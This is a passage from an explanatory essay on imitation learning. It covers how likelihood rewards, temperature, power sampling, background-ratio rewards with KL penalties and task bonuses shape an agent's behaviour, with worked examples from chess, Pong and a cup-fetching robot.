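Zhang and colleagues prove that plain imitation cannot produce this improvement in their setting. If every expert contributes equally in every situation, a perfect imitator's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. Lowering the temperature changes the result because it acts like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders. The imitator plays the right move 40% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most popular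 move plays it every time.

Lowering the temperature helps most in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the model ChessFormer 1000 played against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, from 37.80% to 39.95%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

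A majority vote fails if a single mistake is more common than the correct choice. If 45% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the right move, a model at low temperature always blunders. The cup example has the same problem, since all its failures look alike.

Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the data must be diverse. In common positions, players' moves had lower entropy in the datasets with higher rating limits, and they suggest that this is why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve on its sources. They write that a 1,000-rated player may be a "noisy" 1,500-rated player, but a 1,500-rated player is not a noisy 2,000-rated one. Three datasets are weak evidence for this explanation. Entropy also counts variety among equally good moves, which contains no errors for a vote to correct.

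In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about a world of fictional people and places. They gave each expert 20% of the facts and independent, random errors about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

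Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still surpass them if people write more about what they know, because more of the text on each topic then comes from people who understand it. The same could be true of videos if people mostly film what they do well.

### Single steps and whole sequences

The chess models concentrate probability one character at a time, whereas a likelihood reward concentrates it over whole videos. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* calls the corresponding difference in language models fundamental.

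*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature rescales each next-word distribution separately, while sharpening the distribution over whole sequences reweights complete answers by their total likelihood.

The most probable step and the most probable whole sequence can favour opposite choices. Suppose an expert goes left 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and goes right 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. An agent that takes the most probable step each time goes right. An agent that seeks the most probable whole sequence goes left, because that sequence has a probability of 40% and each sequence on the right has only 6%. The chess result is therefore evidence for concentrating on the experts' most popular choice in each situation, but a likelihood reward doesn't always lead an agent to do that.

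Research on language models offers a closer parallel to whole videos. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from a model's distribution after raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1. The resulting distribution is q_τ from the section on entropy bonuses, with τ = 1/α. Without further training, the method matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning when each had one attempt per problem.

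Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for this success. They found that practical samplers don't reach the intended distribution and mostly keep the most probable candidates. A simple procedure that repeatedly duplicated the most probable partial answers gave much the same gains. They then trained models to match the sharpened distribution, focusing on α = 4, and came much closer to it. Training this way beat ordinary low-temperature generation only when the model was already reasonably well suited to the task. High likelihood is a useful guide to correct answers for some models and tasks, but the gains were noisy even on the mathematics and science questions they used.

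### The scoreboard in Pong

A likelihood reward depends on everything in the picture, including details unrelated to how well the agent is acting. Escontrela and colleagues saw this effect in the Atari game Pong. Their expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every recording. VIPER's agent conceded points while learning, and it tended to behave more erratically once the opponent had scored. Agents were generally more stable when the scoreboard was masked.

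The model predicts each frame from the frames before it, which now contain a score it never saw in training. Its predictions for the ball and paddles can therefore become unreliable too. Escontrela and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to a noisier reward. A fixed penalty for the unfamiliar digit would not explain the problem, since subtracting the same amount from every option leaves the best option unchanged.

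More recordings of the same flawless expert would not help, because an expert that never concedes a point never shows how it would play from behind. Masking worked because people knew which pixels to hide, and listing every irrelevant detail in a video of a kitchen would be much harder. The scoreboard is also the part of the image that shows who is winning, but the likelihood reward treats its pixels like any others.

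### Subtracting ordinary behaviour

Another way to remove incidental details is to compare the expert with ordinary footage, such as recordings of the same robot doing other jobs. Let b(x) be the probability of video x in this footage, which a second video model can estimate. The agent's reward for a whole video becomes

ln p(x) − ln b(x) = ln [p(x)/b(x)]

Suppose the robot stands still in half of the ordinary footage and uses each way of fetching the cup in 1% of it, with other activities making up the rest. The ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for standing still and 0.08/0.01 = 8 for each way of fetching. The rewards are −0.92 and 2.08, so the agent now prefers to fetch the cup.

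This reward recovers the expert's goal under a weaker assumption than noisy rationality. Suppose the expert starts from ordinary habits, b(x), and shifts them towards rewarding behaviour, so that p(x) is proportional to b(x)e^(R(x)). Then ln p(x) − ln b(x) equals R(x) minus a constant. Under this assumption, the operator's reward for fetching the cup is ln(8/0.4) = 3.0 higher than for standing still, and the idle clips are left over from habit.

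Details that are equally common in both sets of recordings cancel. In the crumpled-cloth example, each arrangement of folds is equally likely under both models, so it does not affect the difference. The split among the six rooms cancels too. If people ordinarily open each door half the time, the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for door A and 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 for any room behind door B, so the agent takes door B. Unlike the peak of a density, the peak of this ratio does not move when the coordinates change.

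The choice of background footage matters a great deal. If café staff fetched cups in 90% of the clips (9% for each of the ten ways) and stood still in 5%, the ratios would be 0.89 for each way of fetching and 4 for standing still, so the agent would stand still. In Pong, footage of ordinary games would give the background model conceded points to learn from, but the expert model would still have no training examples of playing from behind.

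### What a penalty for leaving the background does

The ratio reward is fixed, so by the earlier proof some single video is optimal, namely the one with the highest ratio of p to b. Suppose one expert clip in 1,000 shows the robot tapping a calibration marker, which happens in only one ordinary clip in a million. The ratio is 1,000, and the reward is 6.9. An agent given only the ratio reward taps the marker in every attempt and never fetches the cup.

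A KL penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour changes the optimum. With a weight of 1, the objective is

J(q) = E_q[ln p − ln b] − KL(q‖b)

The definition of the divergence gives KL(q‖b) = E_q[ln q − ln b]. Substituting this, the two terms in ln b cancel:

J(q) = E_q[ln p − ln q] = −KL(q‖p)

This is highest, at zero, only when q equals p. The agent therefore reproduces the expert distribution exactly if it can produce all the expert's videos and b gives each of them some probability.

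The proof holds for any background model, so at a penalty weight of 1 the background footage has no influence on the best behaviour, and the agent again copies the expert's idling. Comparison with the background model can help only if the weight is below 1. With a penalty weight of β, the best q(x) is proportional to b(x)[p(x)/b(x)]^(1/β). The table shows the result for the cup example with the calibration marker added.

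| β | Stands still | Fetches the cup | Taps the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Reducing the penalty moderately removes most of the idling and keeps all ten ways of fetching, but reducing it a lot leaves only the marker. Without the marker, success would keep rising towards 100% as β fell, so the best value of β depends on whether the recordings contain a distinctive oddity.

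The penalty includes the entropy of the agent's videos, which is hard to estimate. This estimate can be avoided if the background footage comes from a policy with known action probabilities, acting in the agent's own environment, because the penalty can then compare the two policies' actions instead. In the two-door example, the agent takes door A with a probability proportional to 0.50 × 0.6 and door B with one proportional to 0.50 × 1.4, which gives the expert's 30% and 70%. The 90 motor commands that don't move the arm are not a problem either, because the background policy already divides its 50% among them.

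Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, use the same rearrangement, with the agent's policy from the previous round as the background. They prove that, if the estimate of the ratio is perfect, any new policy that improves the rearranged objective also has a lower reverse KL from the expert, however large the update. Like AIRL, their method estimates the ratio with a classifier, so it doesn't need a density model.

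Arenz and Neumann warn that such ratios are hard to estimate in states that neither the expert nor the agent has visited. This matters for a background policy too clumsy ever to fetch a cup, because it would provide no examples from which to estimate how unusual fetching is. Replacing it with a better policy each round is one way to get those examples.

### Adding a task reward

If someone can check whether the robot has the cup, the agent can receive a bonus λ for success on top of the likelihood reward. When likelihood is the only other reward, a bonus above 0.92 makes fetching the cup better than standing still. Real videos may need a far larger bonus, because the gap between the weighted coin's most probable sequence and a typical one was 162 nats, which a bonus of 10 would barely reduce.

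With a full bonus for video entropy as well, the best q(x) is proportional to p(x)e^λ for successful videos and to p(x) for the others. At λ = 3, the robot fetches the cup in 98.8% of its attempts, using all ten ways equally often, and taps the marker in 0.006%. Subtracting a background model reduces idling by a similar amount at β = 0.5 but also promotes the marker, because the ratio is high for anything distinctive. A task reward is more precise, but it requires someone to define success, which learning from video was supposed to make unnecessary.

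Imitation can also make it harder for an agent to earn a task reward, as it did for Li and colleagues' VIPER agents, although Diffusion Reward benefited from combining the two.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, offer one explanation for such conflicts. They study agents that learn from their own failed attempts by treating whatever state they reached as the goal. An agent that matches the distribution of these attempts also reproduces their detours, so the objective needs a term for reaching the goal quickly. In their experiments, adding behaviour cloning to a goal-reaching algorithm hurt performance. It helped only when the agent copied just the actions it estimated had brought it closer to the goal.

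### Choosing a target

Distribution matching is the right target when people want varied, human-like behaviour. For example, Maia-3, the chess model studied in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, belongs to a line of models trained to imitate human play, including its biases.

 

A practice opponent for beginners should make beginners' mistakes, so a model like the one in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) would not serve this purpose if it always played the most popular move. Simulated drivers in a road safety test also need to make mistakes, not just drive in the most common way. For these uses, the agent needs the full entropy of its videos at τ = 1, or a changing reward with the same effect, such as FORM's.

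A single application may need both the best behaviour and the whole distribution. Ziebart and colleagues propose using their taxi model to recommend routes, which requires finding the best one, and to estimate the probability that a driver will take a particular street, which requires the whole distribution. If the goal is reliable success, a task reward is the safest choice when someone can check the outcome. When nobody can, a background model with a moderate penalty may help, if the footage shows a suitable kind of ordinary behaviour. Likelihood alone is reasonable if the expert's successes look alike and its mistakes differ from one another.

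If the main concern is to avoid unfamiliar actions, the reverse KL is the better choice for a restricted agent, as the obstacle example showed. Arenz and Neumann use it for this reason and accept that the agent may lose some of the expert's variety.

Maximizing likelihood is less cautious than it appears, because the most probable video can be one the expert would almost never produce. Combining a task reward with a minimum log-likelihood, set from held-out expert videos, would discourage improbable actions without pulling the agent towards the most probable video. Subtracting a background model's log-likelihood makes the reward less cautious. For example, a video with a probability of 10^−9 under the expert model and 10^−15 under the background model has a ratio of a million, although the expert would almost never behave that way.
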